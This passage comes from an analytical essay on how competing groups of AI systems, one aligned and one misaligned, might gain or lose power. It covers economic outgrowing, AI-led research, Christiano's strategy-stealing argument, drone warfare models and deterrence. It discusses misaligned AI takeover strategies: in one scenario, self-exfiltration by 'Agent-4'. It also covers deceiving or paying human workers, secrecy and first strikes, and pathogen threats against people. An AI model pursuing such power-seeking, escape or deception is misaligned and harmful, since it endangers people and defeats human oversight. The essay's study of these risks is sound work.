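In the 9-to-1 case, the smaller side's share of all resources falls from 10% to less than 0.002%, even though it becomes 98 times as rich and nobody takes anything from it. The formula can't hold for long, because the larger side's resources would become infinite soon after time 3. Real growth would slow before then for lack of energy, materials or new ideas, so the final gap depends on how long growth keeps accelerating.

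The threshold here is an exponent of 1 in the relationship between size and growth. This exponent is separate from m, so a world could have very indecisive conflicts and growth that speeds up sharply with size. Growth affects a later conflict by changing the ratio of resources the two sides bring to it. For example, in the additive shared-output model with m = 1, the two sides have equal incomes when one has twice the other's resources, but the richer side has 8.5 times its rival's income when it has 89 times the resources.

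### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this argument to countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would let a country use its output to create more labour, which would then produce more output. If growth sped up as a result, the leading country might eventually produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. The essay is openly speculative, and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

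Trade makes it harder to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. If the US has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with each other, they outgrow the US. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the US could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

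The leader would then have to restrict trade, which is expensive because no country makes everything it needs to produce advanced chips. In Forethought's example, suddenly ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader keeps its majority, and if its output doubles every year, it recovers the lost output in about 19 months.

Members of a winning bloc might also worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal players outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would deter a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away. Copies of one AI system may or may not be as united.

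A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would still need factories, robots and power stations, and the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with $1 trillion of capital could overtake that in nine months if its machines doubled every month. If they doubled every year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would take almost nine years, leaving plenty of time for competitors to catch up or for a government to intervene. According to a later note in the essay, the faster case is more plausible because software would by then have improved well beyond AGI.

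### How much AI speeds up AI research

A larger group of AI systems might grow faster mainly because it could do more research on AI itself. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

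The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the degree of automation. A model's ratings of its own contribution need outside checking, although a consistent bias would not explain such a steep rise. Claude's judgement seems to have improved as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

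AI could lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. If AI did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 10%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some components, but people remained involved. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate, which measures how much of the work Claude leads rather than how fast the work goes. Google's finding may soon be out of date, given how much Anthropic's figure changed in six months.

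Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts Anthropic's answer at about 40 times faster, which Redwood considers far too high. Redwood guesses about 5 times, and estimates that the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is about 8. If the speed of progress is a fixed power of research labour, doubling the labour would speed up progress by 14% on Anthropic's figure, 26% on the AI Futures Project's and 35% on Redwood's. On all three estimates, a group with twice its rival's research labour would progress less than twice as fast. The comparison is rough, because a larger group would have more workers rather than faster ones, and would also have more computing power for experiments.

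Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 59, 58 and 57 on a widely used index in late October 2026. If leads in research were already compounding strongly, one company should have begun to pull away, though an index like this can't show a lead that a company keeps to itself.

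### Copying the leader

A smaller group doesn't have to discover everything itself. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which requires access to the stronger model but no stolen secrets.

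How much this helps depends on how long copying takes and how fast the leader improves. If the smaller group adopts every improvement after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage per chip stays at these levels:

| Leader's improvement per year | Advantage if copying takes three months | Advantage if copying takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 13-fold | 1.9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
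| 100-fold | 3.2 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

So a delay that hardly matters now could become a serious handicap if AI speeds up research, unless AI also speeds up copying.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become harder. Once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But this depends on the leader's AI systems keeping its secrets. Agent-4 responded to losing its place by leaking copies of itself, so a leader with misaligned systems might suffer worse leaks than one with human staff.

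Forethought expects a lot of copying by default for a different reason. Companies in the leading country will want to sell their AI abroad, and buyers can learn from what they buy. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort. A single group of AI systems that didn't need the money could stop selling.

Japan and South Korea have almost caught up with American income levels by adopting existing technology. But Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. Technology that is free to copy may still be hard to use without the right skills and equipment.

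### Falling costs

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a group with half its rival's budget can afford whatever performance its rival could afford just over three months earlier. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. A group that runs its own models would not benefit from the part of the decline that comes from removing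 this extra charge.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models. This short lag makes it hard to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of ability.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at each level of performance. If both groups' costs fall by the same proportion, the ratio between those costs doesn't change.

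Lower costs therefore help the smaller group survive more than they help it catch up. If it needs a fixed level of ability to maintain its servers and earn a living, it can get that ability for a thirteenth of the price a year later, which lowers its viability minimum. It gains much less if it must match a standard that its rival keeps raising, as in a race to find software flaws.

### Law, trade and what the weaker side produces

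The larger group can outgrow the smaller one or buy it out, but it can't seize the smaller group's servers as long as courts protect property. Antitrust law may also block some purchases. Forethought expects that a company trying to outgrow the world would have to lobby hard and fight antitrust cases for months or years. These laws protect the smaller group only while the people who enforce them are stronger than the larger group. They also protect owners rather than AI systems, so a copy that escaped from its developer would have no legal claim to the chips it runs on.

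Law can also widen a gap between competitors. The US and its allies restrict exports of AI chips to China, and Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Some chips still get through, though. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

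Trade gives the larger group a reason to keep the smaller one in business, even if the smaller group is worse at everything. Suppose an hour of computing produces either 10 units of research or 4 units of maintenance in the larger group, and 1 unit of either in the smaller. The larger group gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of maintenance it produces, while the smaller group gives up only 1. The smaller group therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in maintenance, and both gain if it trades one unit of maintenance for two units of the larger group's research.

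But the larger group gains only half a unit of research from each exchange. If it took over the smaller group's computers and used them as productively as its own, it would gain 10 units from every hour. Comparative advantage makes trading better than ignoring a weaker neighbour, but not necessarily better than taking what the neighbour has. Trade therefore protects the smaller group only when the law, or what the larger group would lose by fighting, makes taking unattractive.

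The smaller group is safest while it has something its rival can't quickly replace. Forethought argues that AI systems will at first need human workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside whichever country leads. For example, American AI systems might instruct German workers in German factories, and the first advanced robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next ones. This dependence would fade once one group had robots that could build and run a whole supply chain. Even before then, dependence has mixed effects. In Hirshleifer's model, complementarity raised the poorer side's income but weakened its relative position.

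### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a more general argument that a majority can keep its share however the competition works. He assumes that for any strategy unaligned AI systems (those that don't pursue what people want) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

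A group with two thirds of the world's computing power could split into two halves, each as large as its rival. Each half can do whatever the rival does and should end up with as much, so the group keeps its two thirds.

The paradox of power seems to contradict this, because a side with 100 units ended up level with a side that had 50. But the richer side could have kept two thirds of the pool if it had copied its rival and committed three quarters of its resources to fighting. The pool would then have shrunk to 37.5 units, and the richer side's income would have fallen by a third, from 37.5 to 25. A side that wants the highest income now would not make that trade, but a side that cares about its long-run share might.

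Wei Dai, Christiano's main critic in the discussion that followed, objects that AI systems which respect people's wishes may be too restrained to copy a ruthless rival. If users make mistakes and their systems go along with them, those systems will do worse than ones that pursue a goal without interference. Users may also fail to understand a subtle strategy, and so never ask for it. Christiano replies that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy. They could ask for money and continued control over it, and leave the rest to systems that know as much as unaligned ones do about which resources are useful. Wei Dai answers that the systems in Christiano's earlier proposals looked safe because their instructions were much narrower, and that they need broader ones to compete. This is a fair challenge, because someone still has to take the time to check that people remain in control, and a rival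 can skip that step.

Another difficulty is that people may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI system does, and so spend more on themselves today. Christiano thinks this gives the unaligned side a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. In the chip market described above, the advantage would recur every year. If the larger group spends 60% of its earnings on the people it serves and 40% on chips, while its rival spends 80% on chips, the larger group's 2-to-1 lead disappears after one year. After two years, the rival is ahead by 2 to 1.

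Some strategies also can't be copied in time. For example, a surprise attack that destroys the other side leaves nobody to respond. The majority could strike first, but only if it knew about the threat. People also might not try to compete at all. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

If the assumption holds, a misaligned minority can't increase its share by any method that the majority notices, understands and is willing to spend resources on. It has to rely on secrecy, a first strike, reinvesting more than the majority, or people who give it what it wants. If growth speeds up with size, the minority's position gets worse while it waits, so it has reason to act early or to bargain while it still has something to offer.

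The same argument helps an aligned minority much less, because the assumption concerns a misaligned group about the same size as the people's side, not one nine times larger. A misaligned majority could copy whatever the aligned tenth of systems in *The Polarity Problem* did, and would have no users to consult. The aligned systems might keep their tenth if both sides grew at the same rate. If growth rates rose with size, a 9-to-1 disadvantage could become 89 to 1 before any fighting, and the aligned side would depend on laws that the majority had little reason to obey.

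## Decisiveness in automated warfare

Suppose the two groups of AI systems fight with drones and robots, and the larger group has twice as many machines. Human armies with a 2-to-1 lead often fail to win, partly because soldiers unpredictably tire, lose morale or run away. Using machines would remove some of this luck, which should raise decisiveness (m). But machines also fail, and a small force of them may be easier to hide than a small army.

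### Aimed fire and factories

Lanchester's square law applies when every weapon can find and aim at an enemy. Machines that share sensor data should come closer to meeting this condition than soldiers do, because a drone that spots a truck can send the truck's position to every weapon in range.

Under the square law, concentrating forces is more effective than spreading them out. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) studies a commander who divides a fixed force among separate battlefields and knows where the enemy is. To destroy as many enemies as possible under the square law, the commander should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there, with at most one exception. For example, 50 drones sent against one of two groups of 100 equal drones destroy about 13 before they are all destroyed. Sending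 25 against each group destroys only about 6 in total.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that Lanchester's basic equations leave out reinforcements. Reinforcements may decide a war between machines, because new machines can go into battle straight from the factory, while human soldiers take years to grow up and train.

An original calculation adds factories to the equations. Each side starts with 100 machines of equal quality. The richer side builds 20 more each month and the poorer side builds 10. If every machine can find its targets and destroys a tenth of an enemy machine per month, the poorer side runs out after just over 13 months, at which point the richer side has 273.

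If both sides have to search for hidden enemies, as under the linear law, the poorer side survives at the same 2 to 1 resource ratio that eliminates it under aimed fire. Suppose each side again loses 10 machines a month at first. After 13 months, the poorer side still has 66 machines against the richer side's 196. After five years it has about 17 against 617, and it never runs out while its factories keep working.

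Often only one side can hide. In what Slavík and Švígler call mixed combat, hidden defenders aim at attackers who cross open ground, and the attackers can only fire back at the general area. Suppose each defender destroys one attacker a day, while each attacker at first destroys a tenth of a defender a day. A hundred defenders can then hold off up to about 447 attackers. Hiding raises the numerical lead that the attackers need, as an advantage in skill would, but it doesn't make the outcome less certain here, since 500 attackers would win every time.

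Faster targeting doesn't necessarily help the larger side. If both sides destroy targets twice as fast under Lanchester's basic equations, the battle ends in half the time with the same number of survivors.

### Does removing soldiers remove luck?

Hwang's estimates suggested that luck in early modern battles came mostly from causes that affected a whole army at once, such as panic. Machines don't panic, but they can all fail together when an enemy jams their radio links, breaks into their software or finds a flaw in a part they share.

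Weather can also affect a whole force. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 Russian soldiers on 13 November, when Russia attacked under fog, down from 688 the day before. One day's drop could be chance, although an attack would normally give drones more targets.

A force that never flees also loses more when it is defeated. Under the square law, 100 machines that fight 200 equal ones to the end destroy 27 of them and are all destroyed themselves. If they withdraw after losing 30, they destroy only 13 but have 70 left for later battles. A commander can program machines to withdraw, and they would probably do it in better order than frightened soldiers.

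The ability to call off a failing attack matters more. In Rushton (2026), *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, a Ukrainian corps partly blames Russia's heavy losses on deadlines that prevent junior commanders from stopping. An automated force with a rigid goal could likewise keep attacking and take heavy losses.

### Simulated swarms

Simulations come closest to measuring m for drones. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a swarm attacking a valuable target and a second swarm flying out to stop it. The study varied swarm sizes, weapon ranges and rates of fire, and recorded the share of attackers that survived.

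That share falls from nearly all to nearly none as the number of defenders passes what Clark and colleagues call the attackers' effective number. The effective number is proportional to the actual number of attackers and to the 0.6 power of their relative rate of fire. Doubling the rate of fire therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of attackers by about 1.5. The multiplier would be 1.4 under Lanchester's square law and 2 under the linear law, so the simulated swarms are closer to the square law.

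Clark and colleagues fitted a curve to the results. If its logarithm is the natural one, the curve simplifies to:

surviving share of attackers = N² / (N² + D²)

Here N is the attackers' effective number and D is the number of defenders. This is the ratio form with m = 2, but it gives the share of attackers that survive, not their chance of reaching the target. Clark and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't depend on this particular curve. They estimate that about 2N defenders would stop the attack completely, whereas the curve would still leave a fifth of the attackers alive at that point. The outcome may therefore change more sharply with the number of defenders than m = 2 suggests.

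A shorter range can outweigh a faster rate of fire. Against 50 attackers, the formula calls for about 83 defenders with the same range and rate of fire, or about 99 that fire twice as fast but reach only two thirds as far. If the defenders' range is too short, the attackers' effective number rises 10-fold to 100-fold. Tactics also matter. In a battle between two swarms of 40 identically armed drones, the attackers flew around the defenders and won.

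Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, asked how many defenders it takes to protect a target from 50 attackers. The two models that agreed best with their detailed random simulations gave these answers:

| Who has 10% longer range | Defenders needed, first model | Defenders needed, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 52 | 65 |
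| Defenders | 37 | 30 |

Around these numbers, the target goes from almost certain destruction to almost certain survival. This suggests a high m, at least when both sides know exactly what they face. But a commander with 40 defenders who is unsure which side has the longer range can't tell whether 40 is enough.

The results also depend on details of the simulation. In a third model, attackers kept avoiding defenders they had already destroyed, an error that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". That model required only 21 defenders, whichever side had the longer range. Neither team has calibrated its simulations against real weapons.

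### Drones in Ukraine

Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and a much larger economy, and both sides use drones on a huge scale. If drones had made a lead in resources decisive, the front should be moving quickly in Russia's favour.

The front line in Ukraine has hardly moved. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres overall in November 2026. By contrast, Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres that month, and counts it as the fourth month of 2026 in which Russia lost ground overall. Either figure is less than 0.02% of Ukraine's territory. In early November, 15min's *Vos 120 kv. kilometrų nuo metų pradžios*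 put Russia's gains since January at about 120 square kilometres, a thirtieth of the previous year's.

Ukraine's General Staff estimates that Russia lost 68,104 soldiers in November, or about 3,400 for each square kilometre in ISW's estimate. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that this figure doesn't show how many died. i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) reports a similar Western estimate, with a projection of 500,000 losses for the whole year.

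Drones account for a large part of this. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Forces Set New Record* reports that Ukraine's separate drone branch killed or wounded 801 Russian soldiers on 8 November, 27% of the 2,980 losses that Ukraine claimed for the day. Other Ukrainian units also fly drones, so the share for all drones may be higher.

Drones probably haven't produced a decisive result partly because they help whichever side stays hidden. Attackers have to cross open ground, while drone operators can work from cover, much as in mixed combat. Ukraine faces the same problem when it attacks. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) judges that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength, but finds that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

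The war also consists of many fights over separate pieces of land. According to Smart and Pfarrer, Russian forces took or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres in November, but Ukrainian gains elsewhere offset most of this. Winning one village doesn't give an army much more strength to take the next, so small advantages compound slowly.

Cheap weapons also help the poorer side, because the richer side usually has more expensive equipment to lose. If a drone costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of destroying a vehicle worth 100, the poorer side spends an average of 20 units for each vehicle it destroys. This advantage shrinks once the richer side switches to cheap drones too, since it can afford more of them.

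None of this proves that m is low. Ukraine has devoted much of its economy to the war and receives weapons and money from abroad, so the two sides' efforts may be much more equal than their resources. That could produce a stalemate even if m is high.

An army of machines would also not need recruits, whose supply is one of Russia's main limits. An official cited by i24NEWS said Russia would need a broader mobilization to replace its soldiers at the current rate of loss. A group of AI systems could replace its losses as long as it had enough factories, materials and power.

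### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested faster targeting by a much stronger side. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, and 13,000 within a month.

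By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran, now led by its late leader's son, was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

Iran, the weaker side, also hit valuable targets. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reports that it struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at US bases in five countries.

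The number of targets struck measures effort, not success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Once a force has hit everything it can find, striking faster adds little. The enemy can survive on what it has hidden or can rebuild and do without the rest, much as a refuge lets a losing side survive.

Speed can also multiply mistakes. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

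The Iran war is only one case, so it is weak evidence about m. It also wasn't a war between machines. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026). And the US has political limits that a group of AI systems may not have. O'Connor writes that President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats. A group that didn't answer to voters could keep fighting for longer.

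### Machines that need people

To win a war of machines, a side needs weapons, but it also needs someone to mine materials, make chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. People still do most of this work. A group of AI systems could have a third of the world's chips and still lose the use of all of them if the people who run the power stations shut the stations down.

Robots are taking over some physical work near the front. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 30,000 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January. The missions include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. However, driving supplies to the front is much easier for a robot than repairing vehicles.

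Long repairs are hard for robots because small error rates add up. A robot that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better.

Without repairs, a force shrinks even if nobody attacks it. If 5% of its machines break down each month, it has 54% of them left after a year and 29% after two. A group without human support therefore needs robots that can build their own replacements and replace everything else they depend on. Suppose robots last three years, so about a third wear out each year. If the workforce builds one new robot a year for every four it has, it shrinks by about 8% a year. If it builds one for every two, it grows by about 17%. The threshold for survival is one new robot a year for every three,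 whatever the value of m.

Ukraine offers two examples of how supplies can limit an advanced force. Psaropoulos (2026), in *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km*, reports that restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, are hampering Ukraine's air defence. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, a pro-Ukrainian blog, says that Russia made repairs when Ukraine paused its attacks on refineries in late October, which allowed fuel output to recover. Output fell at the fastest rate of the year once the attacks resumed. Skilled repair crews can help a side recover from heavy damage that would otherwise build up with each strike.

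For now, then, a misaligned group's share of computing power overstates its strength unless it also has people working for it. They wouldn't have to support its goals. It could pay them, deceive them or ally itself with a government, as Agent-4 tries to do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The group serving people could also lose its advantage in human support if its rival builds enough capable robots or if people change sides.

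### A floor under the weaker side

Weapons of mass destruction can protect a side that would lose any ordinary fight. Suppose the larger group would gain 50 units by eliminating the smaller one, but would lose 1,000 if the smaller one retaliated. Even if the larger group were certain to win, attacking would leave it worse off on average if the chance of retaliation were above 5%. This holds however decisive the fighting is, because the decisiveness parameter m affects who wins, not how much damage the loser can do first.

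The protection depends on the weapons surviving a surprise attack and on the larger group believing that the smaller group would use them. A group facing elimination has little to lose, so its threat is believable. The threat is much less believable if the larger group takes 1% of the smaller group's resources at a time, because no single loss is worth mutual ruin. The weapons may therefore prevent sudden elimination but not a slow decline. They may even prompt the larger group to attack before the smaller group has finished building them.

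They would also protect the two groups of AI systems unequally. A pathogen kills people but not software, so a misaligned group could use one to threaten the people its rival serves, and its rival couldn't make the same threat. While the misaligned group still relied on human workers, carrying out the threat would destroy its own supply of labour. Once robots could do that work, this restraint would disappear. The group serving people could still threaten its rival's data centres and power stations, which are large, hard to move and easy to find. But the group serving people would have more to lose from a war of mutual destruction, so it might be easier to intimidate even if it had twice the computing power.
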